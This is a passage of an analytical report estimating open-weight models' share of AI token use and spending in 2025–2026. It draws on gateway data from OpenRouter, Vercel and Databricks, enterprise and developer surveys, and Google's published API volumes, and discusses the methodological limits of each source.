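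DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 alone processed 53% of the top ten's tokens. Open-weight models also processed about 75% of the remaining tokens, so their lead doesn't depend on it. But if all its users switched to GPT-6 Luna, closed models' share of the top ten's tokens would rise from 12% to 65%. That is an extreme case, though gateway users do sometimes switch in large numbers. Over the thirty days to December 7, the 1017 version processed 141% more tokens than in the previous thirty days, while the plain V4.1 Flash processed 37% fewer. If "1017" means the model was released on October 17, the comparison exaggerates its growth, because it was unavailable for part of the earlier period.

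The leading open-weight developer has changed several times. According to Tunguz, MiniMax and Kimi overtook DeepSeek, the early leader, in late 2025 and early 2026, and then releases from Xiaomi, Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek changed the order again. These changes make a forecast for any single model nearly useless, but they don't affect the total open-weight share when one open-weight model replaces another.

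#### Swings, launches and free models

The ten models in the table processed 22% fewer tokens than a week earlier. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 and Hy4 flash together lost 46 trillion tokens, more than the net decline for all ten. Their losses and Claude's gain raised the two closed models' share of the group from 7% to 12%. Over the full thirty days, the two closed models had 10% of the top ten's tokens, so the rise between these two weeks doesn't show that closed models are quickly winning customers back.

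Daily figures are noisier still. On the latest day, Monday, December 7, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 was up 47% and GLM 5.3 Flash was up 78%. Much of the increase may come from people returning to work after the weekend.

Hy4 flash had no recorded use in the earlier thirty-day period, then processed about 24 trillion tokens in one week and under 9 trillion in the next. The end of a launch discount could explain this pattern, as could one very large customer that tested the model and left. OpenRouter's rankings don't show why usage fell. Tunguz links jumps in OpenRouter's volume to new releases, which developers test at scale, though volume then tends to stay at its new level. Amazon's Ergo processed 2.5 trillion tokens in its first week, but it is too early to tell how much of that was testing.

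Free models add tokens without adding spending. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which was listed for free, ranked ninth in the December week with 3% of the top ten's tokens. Without the free listing, some of its users would presumably have paid for another model, and others would have sent fewer requests or none. Removing all its tokens raises the closed models' share of the top ten by less than half a percentage point, so free use explains very little of the open-weight lead that week. Free access to a model used as heavily as DeepSeek's would have a much larger effect.

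A few models can't be classified as open-weight or closed. Tinsel Alpha, whose developer is listed only as "stealth", processed 686 billion tokens in its first week. Those tokens count as open-weight use only if the developer eventually releases the weights.

### Vercel

Vercel runs a platform for building and hosting web applications. Its first index covered seven months of traffic from more than 200,000 teams. OpenRouter's traffic is much larger. Its top ten models alone processed 631 trillion tokens in the thirty days to December 7, while Vercel described its own monthly volume in August as tens of trillions.

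Vercel's monthly open-weight share is a deliberately narrow count. According to Vercel's July report, it covers only models that DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai serve themselves on the gateway. It excludes open-weight models from other labs, such as Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, and DeepSeek models served by other companies. The true open-weight share of Vercel's traffic is therefore higher than these figures, by an unknown amount.

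| Month | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spend | Average closed price ÷ average open-weight price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2025 | 7% | unknown | unknown |
| April 2026 | 11% | under 4% | unknown |
| June 2026 | 29% | just under 4% | about 10 |
| July 2026 | 36% | 8.6% | 6.0 |
| August 2026 | 56% | 14% | 7.8 |
| Reported in October 2026 | over 70% | unknown | unknown |

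The August figures come from *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026). On October 19, heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026) reported that the share had passed 70% for the first time. Each index covers the previous month's traffic, so this figure is probably for September.

Daily values show the same rise. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) gives 28.4% for June 24 and 62% for August 22, which was a record at the time and six percentage points above the August average. Quoting the record as the current level is risky, especially for a series that includes promotions and launches.

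Kitson (2026), in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, gives April's share as 13% instead of 11%. Vercel warns that it may revise figures for earlier months when its methods change. This two-point revision is small compared with the twenty-point rise between July and August. The revision would matter more if Vercel had also widened its definition and the newly included models had grown especially fast over the summer.

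#### A low starting point

Google's share of tokens on Vercel's gateway was unusually high in April, at 38%, because use of its cheap Gemini Flash models surged. By July it had fallen to 10.7%. The surge made every other lab's April share smaller, which affects estimates of open-weight growth. The published open-weight share grew by a factor of 3.3 from April to July. With Google's tokens excluded, it grew by a factor of 2.3, from about 18% to about 40%.

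Much of the growth came from DeepSeek. Its share of tokens rose from less than 1% in April to 17% in May, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend* (2026). Its share reached 22.6% in June, more than three-quarters of the open-weight total. In July its cheapest model, V4 Flash, processed nearly a fifth of the gateway's tokens.

Closed models' share of tokens fell from 71% in June to about 64% in July, but their use still grew by 43% because total tokens grew 59%. Open-weight use nearly doubled. Vercel similarly concludes that traffic to Moonshot's Kimi K3 was mostly new demand, since use of the older Kimi models fell only slightly.

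#### The price gap

In Vercel's August figures, open-weight models had 56% of tokens and 14% of spend. Suppose customers bought 100 tokens for $100. The 56 open-weight tokens cost $14, or $0.25 each, and the 44 closed tokens cost $86, or about $1.95 each. A closed token therefore cost 7.8 times as much as an open-weight one on average, and Vaughan-Nichols reaches the same number. Because Vercel rounds both shares to whole percentages, the true ratio could be between about 7.4 and 8.3.

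The average price gap on Vercel is one that few customers would see between two comparable models. At July list prices, the median leading open-weight model cost only about 15% less than GPT-5.2, while DeepSeek V4 Flash cost roughly 90% less (Tunguz, 2026). Vercel's average gap is so wide because customers buy huge numbers of tokens from the cheapest open-weight models and also buy Anthropic's tokens, which cost 4.4 times the average of every other lab's in July.

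The gap narrowed in July and widened again in August because this mix changed. Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2 cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models, and July was the first month in which customers used them much. Kitson reports that the average price of all tokens fell by 23.2% in August. Combined with the shares in the table, that implies that the average open-weight price fell by about 20% and the average closed price rose by about 5%. If prices had stayed at July's levels, customers' move to open-weight models would still have lowered the overall average by about 24%. That move therefore explains essentially the whole fall, since the effects of the two price changes roughly cancelled out.

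Vercel values every request at the developer's published price, even when the customer has negotiated a discount. If large customers pay less than list price for closed models, the real gap is smaller than 7.8 and the open-weight share of real spending is higher than 14%.

### Databricks

Databricks sells software for storing and analysing company data. Its AI Index draws on anonymized traffic from thousands of enterprises that use its Unity Gateway. Open-weight models' share of this traffic, measured in tokens, rose from 7.3% in July 2026 to 30.9% at the start of November.

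Databricks classifies models by family, counting GLM, Kimi, DeepSeek, Qwen, Llama, GPT-OSS and Gemma as open-weight and Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok as proprietary. This definition of open-weight is broader than Vercel's, so the difference in definitions can't explain why Databricks's share is lower than Vercel's 36% in July.

The chart of open-weight and proprietary shares covers only models that Databricks hosts. The gateway also passes requests to outside providers, and the index includes this traffic in its charts of individual labs. For example, hosted models might process 100 tokens, 31 of them on open-weight models, while outside providers process another 50. The open-weight share of all gateway traffic would then be 21% if all 50 went to proprietary models and 54% if all 50 went to open-weight models.

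The lower figure is more plausible, because a company that already has a contract with Anthropic or OpenAI has an obvious reason to route requests there. The lab charts can't be used to check this, because they break down proprietary and open-weight tokens by lab separately and don't show the ratio between the two.

Growth in the hosted chart does not necessarily reflect growth across the companies' whole AI use. If a company moves its Claude traffic from Databricks' servers to Anthropic's, the hosted open-weight share rises even if the company uses no more open-weight tokens. A newly hosted open-weight model could also attract requests that customers used to send to another provider. The rise from 7.3% to 30.9% is too large for such moves to be the most likely explanation, but they may have contributed.

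### How fast gateway users change models

Gateways make it easy to switch models, and their customers often do. Among thousands of Vercel teams that used more than 10 million tokens in both June and July, three in four changed at least a tenth of their model mix, and three in five changed at least a quarter. In July, 81% of tokens ran on models that had not been on the gateway six months earlier. *Teams are moving to new models* (Cawley, 2026) reports that by November most traffic ran on models less than two months old, and that models on Vercel have a half-life of six weeks.

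New models can attract customers within hours. In Vercel's *Jev is the fastest-adopted model in AI Gateway history*, Kitson reports that almost 13% of paying teams tried Jev within a day of its launch. Jev is a specialised model from TypeSafe AI that returns structured answers for software to use. Trying a model is a much weaker commitment than relying on it. GLM 5.2's customer numbers grew faster than its token use in its first two weeks, though its daily tokens still grew about fiftyfold by the end of June.

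Many of these early customers leave. Tunguz estimates in *The AI Colander* that models keep between high single digits and about 40% of their customers over several months, compared with roughly 90% for business software. A model's total volume can hold steady even when almost all its customers change. A US export-control order took Anthropic's Fable 5 offline for about three weeks in June, and when it came back, its daily volume returned to almost exactly its earlier level, although nine in ten of the teams that used it in July had never used it before.

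In April, Vercel's customers with more than 10 million requests a month regularly used an average of 35 models, where Vercel defines regular use as at least 100 requests per model. Such a customer can send simple requests to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model, then adjust the proportions when prices change. This lets it use DeepSeek more without abandoning Claude.

Outside gateways, old models seem to last longer. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* (2026), based on records from companies whose software Datadog monitors, found that OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, was still the most common in March 2026, even though OpenAI had already removed it from ChatGPT. Datadog measured how commonly a model appears in request records, so its finding isn't directly comparable with Vercel's token shares. It is still a good reason not to assume that all companies change models as quickly as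 Vercel's most active customers.

### Why the three shares differ

OpenRouter has the highest open-weight share, followed by Vercel and then Databricks. In June, open-weight models accounted for 69% of OpenRouter's tokens and 29% of Vercel's. In July, they accounted for 36% of Vercel's tokens and 7.3% of Databricks' hosted traffic. This ranking is consistent with what is known about the services' customers.

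People choose a gateway partly for the models they expect to use. Access to hundreds of models helps a developer who wants the cheapest acceptable one this week much more than a developer who wants only Claude. Sacra's *Chinese models drive OpenRouter growth* describes OpenRouter as a market where developers buy enough quality for each task, and where Chinese labs' models account for more than half of use. Tunguz calculates in *Model Release Exhaustion* that in the week of August 10, the models that made up about 80% of OpenRouter's named tokens cost an average of $0.50 per million, compared with $20 for Fable 5. The cheaper group scored about 77% as high as the best available model on a standard index of capability, which is enough for much routine work.

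The type of work also matters. Consumer applications produced 63% of Vercel's tokens in April but only 43% of its spend. A personal assistant can often use a cheap model because the user will notice and correct a bad answer. Databricks' customers are enterprises working with their own business data, so they probably have more tasks where a mistake would be serious. They may also need approval from lawyers or security staff before using a new Chinese model, which would delay adoption even if the model were good enough.

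Agents increase the effect of price on token shares. An agent is a program that calls a model repeatedly, using tools between calls, and it usually resends the earlier conversation each time. A single question with 10,000 tokens of background uses 10,000 input tokens. An agent that starts with the same background and makes 20 calls, adding 1,000 tokens after each, uses 390,000. A company that runs thousands of such jobs has a strong incentive to find a cheap model, and it then adds far more to that model's token count than a company that answers single questions.

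In April, requests that ended with the model calling a tool made up 22.2% of Vercel's requests and 58.9% of its tokens. They used about 2.6 times as many tokens each as the average request and about five times as many as the other requests, though Vercel presents the 2.6 figure as the comparison with the other requests. a16z's *State of AI*, the venture capital firm's page on the OpenRouter study, calls this kind of use the fastest-growing on OpenRouter. A rise in open-weight models' share of tokens could therefore come partly from users of cheap models running longer jobs, without anyone else changing models.

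Large buyers of closed models often bypass gateways. They can negotiate directly with Anthropic or OpenAI, and a company that spends $10 million a year would save about $500,000 by avoiding a 5% fee. Tunguz notes that traffic on these developers' own services doesn't appear in OpenRouter's rankings. If a group of companies sent 100 tokens through a gateway, 70 of them to open-weight models, and bought another 200 directly from closed developers, the gateway would record an open-weight share of 70% when the real share was 23%. Gateways also miss self-hosted models and requests sent straight to DeepSeek, which makes the recorded open-weight share too low. They carry only a fraction of the world's AI use.

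These explanations are reasonable, but none of the three companies publishes enough detail to measure how much each explanation contributes. A delay in adoption could also explain the differences between their shares. Databricks' share in early November was close to Vercel's in June, and Vercel passed 70% about three months after OpenRouter had reached 69%. Databricks' share should keep rising towards the others if cautious customers are just slower to adopt, but it could level off much sooner if they have different work to do.

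### Customized models in gateway traffic

Every model in OpenRouter's December top ten has the name of a developer's own standard release. OpenRouter has also listed fine-tunes by other groups, such as Nous Research's Hermes models, but the tenth-place model processed 3.7 trillion tokens in the December week, and a customized model would need similar traffic to make the list. T-Tech's retrained Qwen handles 116 million requests a month. If each request used 2,000 tokens, which is a guess, the model would process about 54 billion tokens a week, or 1.5% of the tenth-place total.

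T-Tech has no reason to use a public gateway for this model. Gateways are useful because they offer many models and hosts, but a private fine-tune is normally available from one host or from the company's own servers, so the company's software can call it directly. Customized models are therefore likely to be rarer in gateway traffic than in open-weight use generally.

Vercel's monthly count excludes nearly all customized open-weight models because it covers only labs that serve their own models. A company that fine-tunes Kimi and runs the result on Fireworks adds nothing to the open-weight share, even if its requests pass through Vercel. The rise in that share from 7% to over 70% therefore comes from the use of standard models on their developers' servers. Databricks' definition is broader, but it groups models by family and doesn't separate a retrained Qwen from the original.

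Customized models can also look like closed ones. Cursor built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, but a customer who sees only the new name could easily assume Cursor trained it from scratch. The same is true of any specialised model whose developer doesn't disclose where its weights came from. A gateway's logs can't show the origin of the weights, because they record the model name on the request.

Gateway token counts help estimate o, the open-weight share of hosted API traffic in the accounting identity, but give almost no information about m, the customized fraction of that open-weight use. Applying one month's m to another month would be a mistake. If customized models process a constant 1% of a gateway's tokens while the open-weight share rises from 11% to 70%, the customized fraction of open-weight use falls from 9.1% to 1.4%. An analyst who kept using 9.1% would estimate that customized models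 process 6.4% of all tokens, more than six times the true figure.

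## Enterprise surveys and spending estimates

Pollsters can ask executives about all the AI their companies use, so surveys can cover companies that bypass public gateways. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures estimates in its annual report on enterprise AI, *2026* (2026), that open-weight models account for 19% of companies' AI use but 4% of their spending on models. Menlo has invested in both Anthropic and OpenRouter.

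### From answers to a market share

A pollster asks people who make decisions about AI at their companies which models the companies use, and analysts combine the answers into a percentage. That percentage depends heavily on the question and on how much weight each company gets.

| Company | Tokens a month | Open-weight tokens | Open-weight share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 billion | 5 billion | 50% |
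| B | 10 billion | 1 billion | 10% |
| C | 80 billion | 0 | 0% |

If the pollster asks whether companies use open models, two of the three say yes, or 67%. If the pollster asks what share of their workload runs on open models, the average answer is 20%. That average counts A and C equally, although C uses eight times as many tokens. Weighting the answers by tokens lowers the share to 6%. The open-weight share of spending is only 1.3% if open-weight tokens cost $0.20 per million and closed ones cost $1, because the companies then spend $1,200 on open-weight models and $94,000 on closed ones.

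The high percentages in many headlines come from survey questions that ask whether an organization uses open models. McKinsey's *Open source technology in the age of AI*, for example, reports that 63% of respondents' organizations use an open source AI model, counting light and heavy users alike.

Questions about workloads get closer to actual use, but a workload has no fixed size. An executive whose company has ten AI applications, two of them on open-weight models, might reasonably answer that 20% of its workloads use open-weight models. If one of the other eight is a coding agent that uses 90% of the company's tokens, the open-weight share of tokens is below 10%.

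### The Menlo series

Menlo uses the term "open-source" but counts models such as Llama, DeepSeek and Kimi, so its figures cover open-weight models in general. Over the years, it has changed both its sample and how it describes the share.

| Survey | Respondents | What the share describes | Open-weight share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | 600 IT decision-makers at companies with 50 or more employees | Workloads | 19% |
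| June–July 2025 | 150 technical leaders at large enterprises and funded startups | Workloads | 13% |
| November 2025 | 495 US enterprise decision-makers | Workloads, as an approximation of spending | 11% |
| September 2026 | About 400 US enterprise decision-makers | Tokens | 19% |

The 2024 sample size comes from Newsio's *Business spending on AI surged 500% this year to $13.8 billion* (2024). In its mid-2025 update, Menlo Ventures (2025) defined large enterprises as those with at least 5,000 employees and included startups that had raised at least $5 million. Respondents estimated what share of their AI workloads used each model, and Menlo weighted the answers by the scale of each company's application. Menlo said the resulting market shares reflected production use, "not spend".

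A little over four months later, Menlo's annual report, *2025*, described the same question and weighting. But Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025) presented the results as estimated shares of dollars spent, after comparing them with companies' published finances where they could. They estimated Anthropic's share of the market at 40% and that of open-weight models at 11%.

The 2026 report changes the description again. According to *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026), a Chinese news article about the report, Menlo now gives open-weight models 11% of tokens and 6% of spending for September 2025. Yet Menlo still describes Anthropic's 40% as a share of spending. Menlo may have recalculated the open-weight figures from better data. If it only relabelled the 11%, the 2025 token share was actually higher, because open-weight tokens cost less than closed ones. The rise to 19% would then be smaller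 than eight points.

The earlier decline is easier to believe, at least from 2024 to late 2025. Tully and colleagues attribute it partly to the lack of a major Llama release since April, as Llama was still the most widely used open-weight model in enterprises. In the mid-2025 update, Menlo Ventures also cited the difficulty of deploying open-weight models, companies' reluctance to use Chinese APIs and a performance gap of nine to twelve months. One respondent had tried Llama and DeepSeek, then moved all production work to closed models.

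The suppliers had changed almost completely by September 2026. Chinese models accounted for about a tenth of enterprise open-weight use in late 2025, but according to 岳 they accounted for 89% of open-weight spending in 2026, including 61% for Kimi and 15% for DeepSeek. Llama had 7%. The 19% in 2026 therefore doesn't reflect a return to the models companies used in 2024.

Kimi leads in spending, but DeepSeek may be used more. In Vercel's July figures, Kimi K3 cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models. If Menlo's respondents paid prices in that ratio, DeepSeek processed about 2.7 times as many tokens as Kimi.

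### Checking the shares against prices

岳 gives Menlo's average prices for September 2026 as about $0.13 per million tokens for open-weight models and $0.70 for closed ones. With a 19% token share, the conversion formula gives

s = 0.19 × 0.13 / (0.19 × 0.13 + 0.81 × 0.70) = 0.0247 / 0.5917 = 4.2%

This agrees with Menlo's reported 4%. The inputs are all rounded, but the unrounded values would still give a spend share between 3.9% and 4.5%.

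The check shows that a 19% share of tokens and a 4% share of spending are consistent with each other, but not that either figure is right. If the true token share were 30%, the same prices would give a spending share of 7.4%, and those figures would be just as consistent. The check would also pass automatically if Menlo calculated one of the four figures from the other three.

A similar calculation for the previous year gives a stranger result, with closed tokens costing only about twice as much as open-weight ones. 财联社's *Anthropic投资人：美国企业的开源支出账单近9成流向中国公司* (2026) puts the average open-weight price a year earlier at $0.45 per million tokens. If open-weight models accounted for 11% of tokens and 6% of spending, the average closed price must have been about $0.87, or between $0.76 and $1.00 after allowing for rounding.

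Nagle and Yue found a much wider gap on OpenRouter between May and September 2025, when closed tokens cost more than six times as much as open-weight tokens. At that price ratio, an 11% open-weight token share would have meant a spend share of 1.9%, not 6%. Menlo's respondents used different models and may have paid more for Llama from a large cloud provider than OpenRouter's customers paid for DeepSeek. Even so, Menlo's 2025 figures look less reliable than its 2026 ones, in which closed tokens cost 5.4 times as much as open-weight tokens. Vercel's customers paid 7.8 times as much for closed tokens in August.

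#### More tokens than the respondents could buy

观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026) reports that companies' use of open-weight models grew 22.5-fold in a year to about 2,900 trillion tokens a month, while closed-model use grew 12.1-fold. These growth rates would raise the open-weight share from 11% to 18.7%, consistent with the published 19%.

At $0.13 per million tokens, 2,900 trillion tokens a month cost $377 million, or about $4.5 billion a year. The 400 respondents control a little over $4 billion of AI spending, according to SaaStr's *AI Spend Hit $177 Billion This Year* (2026), and only a small part of that can have gone to open-weight models. Menlo must therefore have scaled up the answers to a far larger market or taken the volume from other data, so the token figures depend on more than the survey answers.

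The volume also helps explain why the share among companies is only 19% when OpenRouter's is much higher. If 2,900 trillion tokens are 19% of corporate use, the total is about 15,300 trillion a month. Menlo Ventures puts agents' use of OpenRouter at 130.9 trillion tokens a week, or 80% of the gateway's traffic, so OpenRouter handles roughly 710 trillion a month in total. That is less than 5% of Menlo's corporate total.

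Corporate buyers also seem to switch providers less readily than gateway customers do. In the mid-2025 survey, Menlo Ventures found that 66% of builders had upgraded to a newer model from their existing provider in the past year, and only 11% had switched providers.

### What counts as spending

Menlo has published three totals for enterprise AI spending in 2024: $13.8 billion, $11.5 billion and $8.5 billion. The second is lower because Tully and colleagues stopped counting inference. The third probably excludes the cost of training models. The 2026 report also lowers the total for 2025 from $37 billion to $33 billion. The $4 billion difference equals the earlier report's figure for training infrastructure.

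Excluding inference matters more for open-weight models than for closed ones. In the 2025 report, Menlo's market total included payments to model developers for their APIs but excluded "inference and model serving" by companies such as AWS and Fireworks. Companies that use Claude usually pay Anthropic or one of its cloud partners, while companies that use Llama pay a hosting provider or rent GPUs and host the model themselves, and Meta may receive nothing. If the 2026 spending figures follow the same rule, the 4% leaves out much of what companies pay to run open-weight models.

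Anyone who multiplies the 4% by a total from another source should first check whether the two cover the same spending. Dubach, in *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue*, calls Menlo's $37 billion the narrowest published estimate for 2025. Adding up the revenue of 68 vendors gave $100 billion to $135 billion. Four percent of $37 billion is about $1.5 billion, and 4% of $135 billion is $5.4 billion. Neither result is a sound estimate of open-weight spending, because both totals include products other than model access.

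Payment records offer some independent support for a low spend share. Ara Kharazian, lead economist at the expense platform Ramp, said in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026) that business spending on open-weight models was growing at a "marginal but meaningful" rate. It tended to spike when a new Chinese model attracted attention. PwC's chief AI engineer, Scott Likens, told Kulp that clients were very interested in open-weight models but that he did not yet see use at scale. Both were describing what they see among corporate customers in general, and neither gave a percentage. Like other spending data, payment records capture self-hosting poorly.

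### The a16z survey of large companies

*Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports a survey of 100 executives conducted for the venture capital firm a16z, an investor in OpenAI. All of them worked at companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, and more than half of the companies had over 10,000 employees.

Over a third of these companies preferred closed models, a share that had risen steadily since a16z's first survey in March 2024. The executives cited the pace of improvement in closed models, a shortage of AI specialists at their companies and, to the surprise of Wang and colleagues, data security. They also said the total costs of open and closed models were converging. Large companies had moved away from fine-tuning towards writing better prompts and sending different tasks to different models, while startups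 often deployed fine-tuned open-weight models.

The finding that "over a third" prefer closed models can't be converted directly into market share, because the others may have no preference, and a company that prefers open-weight models may still use closed ones for most of its work. In an earlier survey, a16z (2024) found that 46% of respondents preferred or strongly preferred open source models going into 2024. Menlo's estimate of the open-weight share then fell from 19% to 11% by late 2025, so the stated preference was a poor guide to what companies later used.

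Still, the a16z results are compatible with Menlo's low share in late 2025. Both firms surveyed companies that spend heavily on AI. Menlo's 2026 respondents controlled an average of about $10 million each, and a16z's companies spent an average of about $7 million on language models alone. Companies that spend this much can afford the leading closed models and often already have contracts with the cloud providers that sell them.

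### The Mozilla and SlashData survey of developers

Open-weight models look far more popular among developers. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* describes a global survey that the research firm ran with Mozilla in May 2026. Of 1,494 developers who were adding AI features to applications, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones. Some used both, while 29% used only open models and 21% used only closed ones.

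Among developers who used open models, 51% had them in production, compared with 63% for users of closed models. Multiplying these percentages by the adoption rates gives the shares of all the developers, about 40% with an open model in production (0.79 × 0.51) and about 45% with a closed one (0.71 × 0.63). Open models led by eight points in adoption but trailed by about four points in production.

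The production gap comes mostly from larger companies. Among professional developers at companies with 2 to 50 employees, 54% of closed-model users had one in production, about the same as for open models. At companies with more than 1,000 employees, 73% of closed-model users did, while the share for open models stayed between 53% and 57% across all company sizes. Menlo and a16z mainly sampled companies that resemble the larger ones, so their surveys should find less open-weight use than one that counts every developer equally.

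SlashData attributes the gap to the work of running the models, because developers named poor model performance less often than most other problems. Mozilla's full figures support this only moderately. High infrastructure costs were a challenge for 27% of developers, maintenance for 24%, and deployment or scaling for 23%, but 18% had difficulty fine-tuning or customizing the models and 17% said model performance wasn't good enough. Developers could name several problems, and these percentages don't show which one stopped a project.

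A 79% adoption rate and a 19% token share can both be right. Suppose that 40% of companies run an open-weight model in production and that these companies use as much AI as the others. If they sent a little under half of their traffic to open-weight models, those models would process 19% of all tokens. This example can't test either survey, because the real populations differ too much.

Mozilla's publicity mixes the survey with other kinds of evidence. When it launched the report, Mozilla said open models powered about a third of real-world AI use and received 4% of the revenue. Developers' answers about whether they use a model aren't enough to calculate either number. Both resemble the figures researchers obtained from OpenRouter's traffic in 2025, but OpenRouter's customers aren't representative of AI users.

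### Errors in the samples

For a share of 13% among 150 companies, the usual margin of error is at most about 5 percentage points either way, if the companies are a random sample and each counts equally. Chance alone could therefore easily explain the fall from 13% to 11% between Menlo's two 2025 surveys.

Unequal weights make the error larger. If company i has weight wᵢ, a sample gives about as much information as an equally weighted sample of size

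n* = (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ²

If 20 of 400 companies each use fifty times as much AI as each of the other 380, n* is about 38, and the margin of error for a 19% share grows from about 4 points to more than 12. A few heavy users switching from Claude to Kimi could then move the whole estimate. AI spending seems very uneven. SaaStr reports that the average company in Menlo's 2026 survey spent about 2.5 times its planned amount, while the median company spent about 1.2 times, and that a small group of heavy users drives the totals.

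None of these calculations accounts for bias in who takes part in the surveys. Wang and colleagues state that they drew participants from a vendor's database, not at random, and that companies with advanced AI programmes may be overrepresented. They found that 78% of companies used OpenAI's models in production. VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026), a September survey with 102 qualified respondents, reported 41% among companies with AI in production. OpenAI may have lost some customers in the months between the surveys, but the 37-point difference more likely comes from different samples and questions. An open-weight share estimated from either kind of sample could be wrong by a similar amount.

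Menlo's last two surveys covered only the United States. SlashData found that 89% of developers used open models in Greater China and in the rest of East Asia, ten points above the global average. Applying Menlo's 19% to Chinese companies in a worldwide estimate would therefore probably give far too low a figure for them. Geography doesn't explain the whole difference between developers and companies, though. According to Mozilla, closed models led in adoption only in South America and Western Europe, so open models were at least level with them in North America.

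### Respondents who don't know

Pollsters often define "decision-maker" broadly. Morning Consult's *The State of Enterprise AI* (2026), based on the firm's own July 2026 survey, included anyone with a manager's title or above who influenced strategy, operations, resources or other business decisions. Morning Consult also ran Menlo's 2026 survey, whose respondents probably know more about AI because they are responsible for large AI budgets, though someone can approve a budget without knowing which models it covers.

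In a VentureBeat survey of about a hundred enterprises, 27% either could not say with confidence which of their models were open-weight or did not know. Most of those that ran open-weight models could not say whether any came from a Chinese lab. With so few respondents, the 27% could easily be off by nine points, but even 18% would be a serious problem for a survey that asks people to divide their use between model families.

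Suppose people responsible for 27% of corporate use can't say whether their models are open-weight, and the others correctly report an open-weight share of 19%. The true share could then be anywhere from 14%, if the first group uses no open-weight models, to 41%, if it uses only open-weight models. Neither extreme is likely, but the range is much wider than the margin of error for 400 respondents.

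Purchased software is an obvious source of this confusion. Tully and colleagues found that companies bought 76% of their AI applications and built the rest. An executive who signs a contract for Cursor's Composer 2, for example, may not know that it is a modified Kimi model. Such mistakes probably lead surveys to understate the use of open-weight models, especially customized ones. The market shares also don't separate modified models from original ones, although Menlo did ask developers about post-training.

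### Sponsors' interests

Menlo and a16z each found that the AI lab they had invested in led the enterprise market. In late 2025, Tully and colleagues estimated that Anthropic had 40% of spending and OpenAI 27%. In January 2026, Wang and colleagues put OpenAI's share at about 56%.

The samples could explain this even if the analysis was unbiased. Wang and colleagues left out AI coding startups, which are among Anthropic's heaviest users, while Menlo weighted answers by the scale of enterprise and startup applications. Both firms disclosed their investments and compared their results with public financial data. But each firm chose whom to survey, and that choice can change a lab's share by far more than the eight-point rise in Menlo's estimate of the open-weight share in 2026.

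Menlo's interests don't all favour closed models. Anthropic gains when companies stay with Claude, but OpenRouter gains when they try many models, including open-weight ones. Mozilla campaigns for open models and urged companies to "Be owners, not renters" when it published its report. Its announcement opened with the shrinking performance gap and falling costs, but also reported that open models reach production less often. Menlo likewise reported growth in open-weight tokens as well as in Anthropic's share. The sponsors' interests are therefore a better reason to distrust their choice of headline than to reject the survey answers.

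## Use that public data does not capture

Gateways record only a small part of the world's AI traffic. They miss the use of closed models through the developers' own apps and APIs, which makes the open-weight share look too high. They also miss open-weight models run on private machines, which makes the share look too low.

Suppose a gateway records T tokens, O of them on open-weight models. If unrecorded use adds C closed tokens and H open-weight ones, the share of all use is

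(O + H) / (T + C + H)

With O = 70 and T = 100, the gateway's share is 70%. If C is 1,000 and H is 500, the true share is 36%. Doubling H to 1,000 raises the true share to 51%. When unrecorded use is this much larger than recorded use, the true share depends almost entirely on the ratio of H to C.

### Direct use of closed models

Google announces each quarter how many tokens customers process through the API for its own models. Google's *Q4 earnings call* describes this as "direct API use by our customers", so the count excludes the Gemini app, AI answers in Search and AI features in office software. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) collects the figures. The monthly column below converts them to 30-day totals.

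| Quarter | API tokens per minute | API tokens per 30 days | Gemini app monthly users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q3 2025 | 7 billion | 302 trillion | 650 million |
| Q4 2025 | over 10 billion | over 432 trillion | over 750 million |
| Q1 2026 | 16 billion | 691 trillion | not stated |
| Q2 2026 | 22 billion | 950 trillion | 950 million |
| Q3 2026 | nearly 32 billion | about 1,380 trillion | over 1 billion |

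The ten most used models on OpenRouter processed 631 trillion tokens in the thirty days to December 7, or 46% of Google's latest monthly figure. OpenRouter's full volume is higher because hundreds of models rank below tenth. But Google announced its figure in late October, when its API traffic had just grown by 40% in three months. If that growth continued, the top ten's volume was closer to 40% of Google's during those thirty days.

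The two volumes also overlap. When a programmer calls Gemini through OpenRouter, OpenRouter sends the request to Google, which presumably counts the tokens too, so adding the totals would count them twice.

Closed models can lose share on a gateway while their total use grows quickly. Google's API traffic roughly tripled between the fourth quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, the same period in which open-weight models came to handle most of the tokens on Vercel's gateway.

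OpenAI said its API processed 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025, when Google's processed 7 billion. OpenAI's figure is too old to compare with OpenRouter's December traffic. If OpenAI's API had grown as fast as Google's since then, it would process about 27 billion tokens a minute, and OpenRouter's top ten would equal about a quarter of OpenAI's and Google's combined API volume. Including Anthropic and the cloud companies that resell closed models would lower that fraction further.

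#### Apps, search and office software

API traffic is probably the smaller part of what Google processes. In October 2025 the company said it handled more than 1,300 trillion tokens a month across all its products, while its API figure was about 302 trillion. The other three-quarters came from products such as the Gemini app and Search. If the proportions were the same a year later, Google's total would be around 5,900 trillion a month, more than nine times the volume of OpenRouter's top ten. The proportions may well have changed, since API traffic grew more than fourfold and app users by only 54%.

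User counts, such as the 950 million in Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026), can't replace token totals because light and heavy users each count once. Google doesn't publish daily use of the app, according to Rijo. AI answers in Search add another difficulty because a person can generate tokens there without choosing to use AI.

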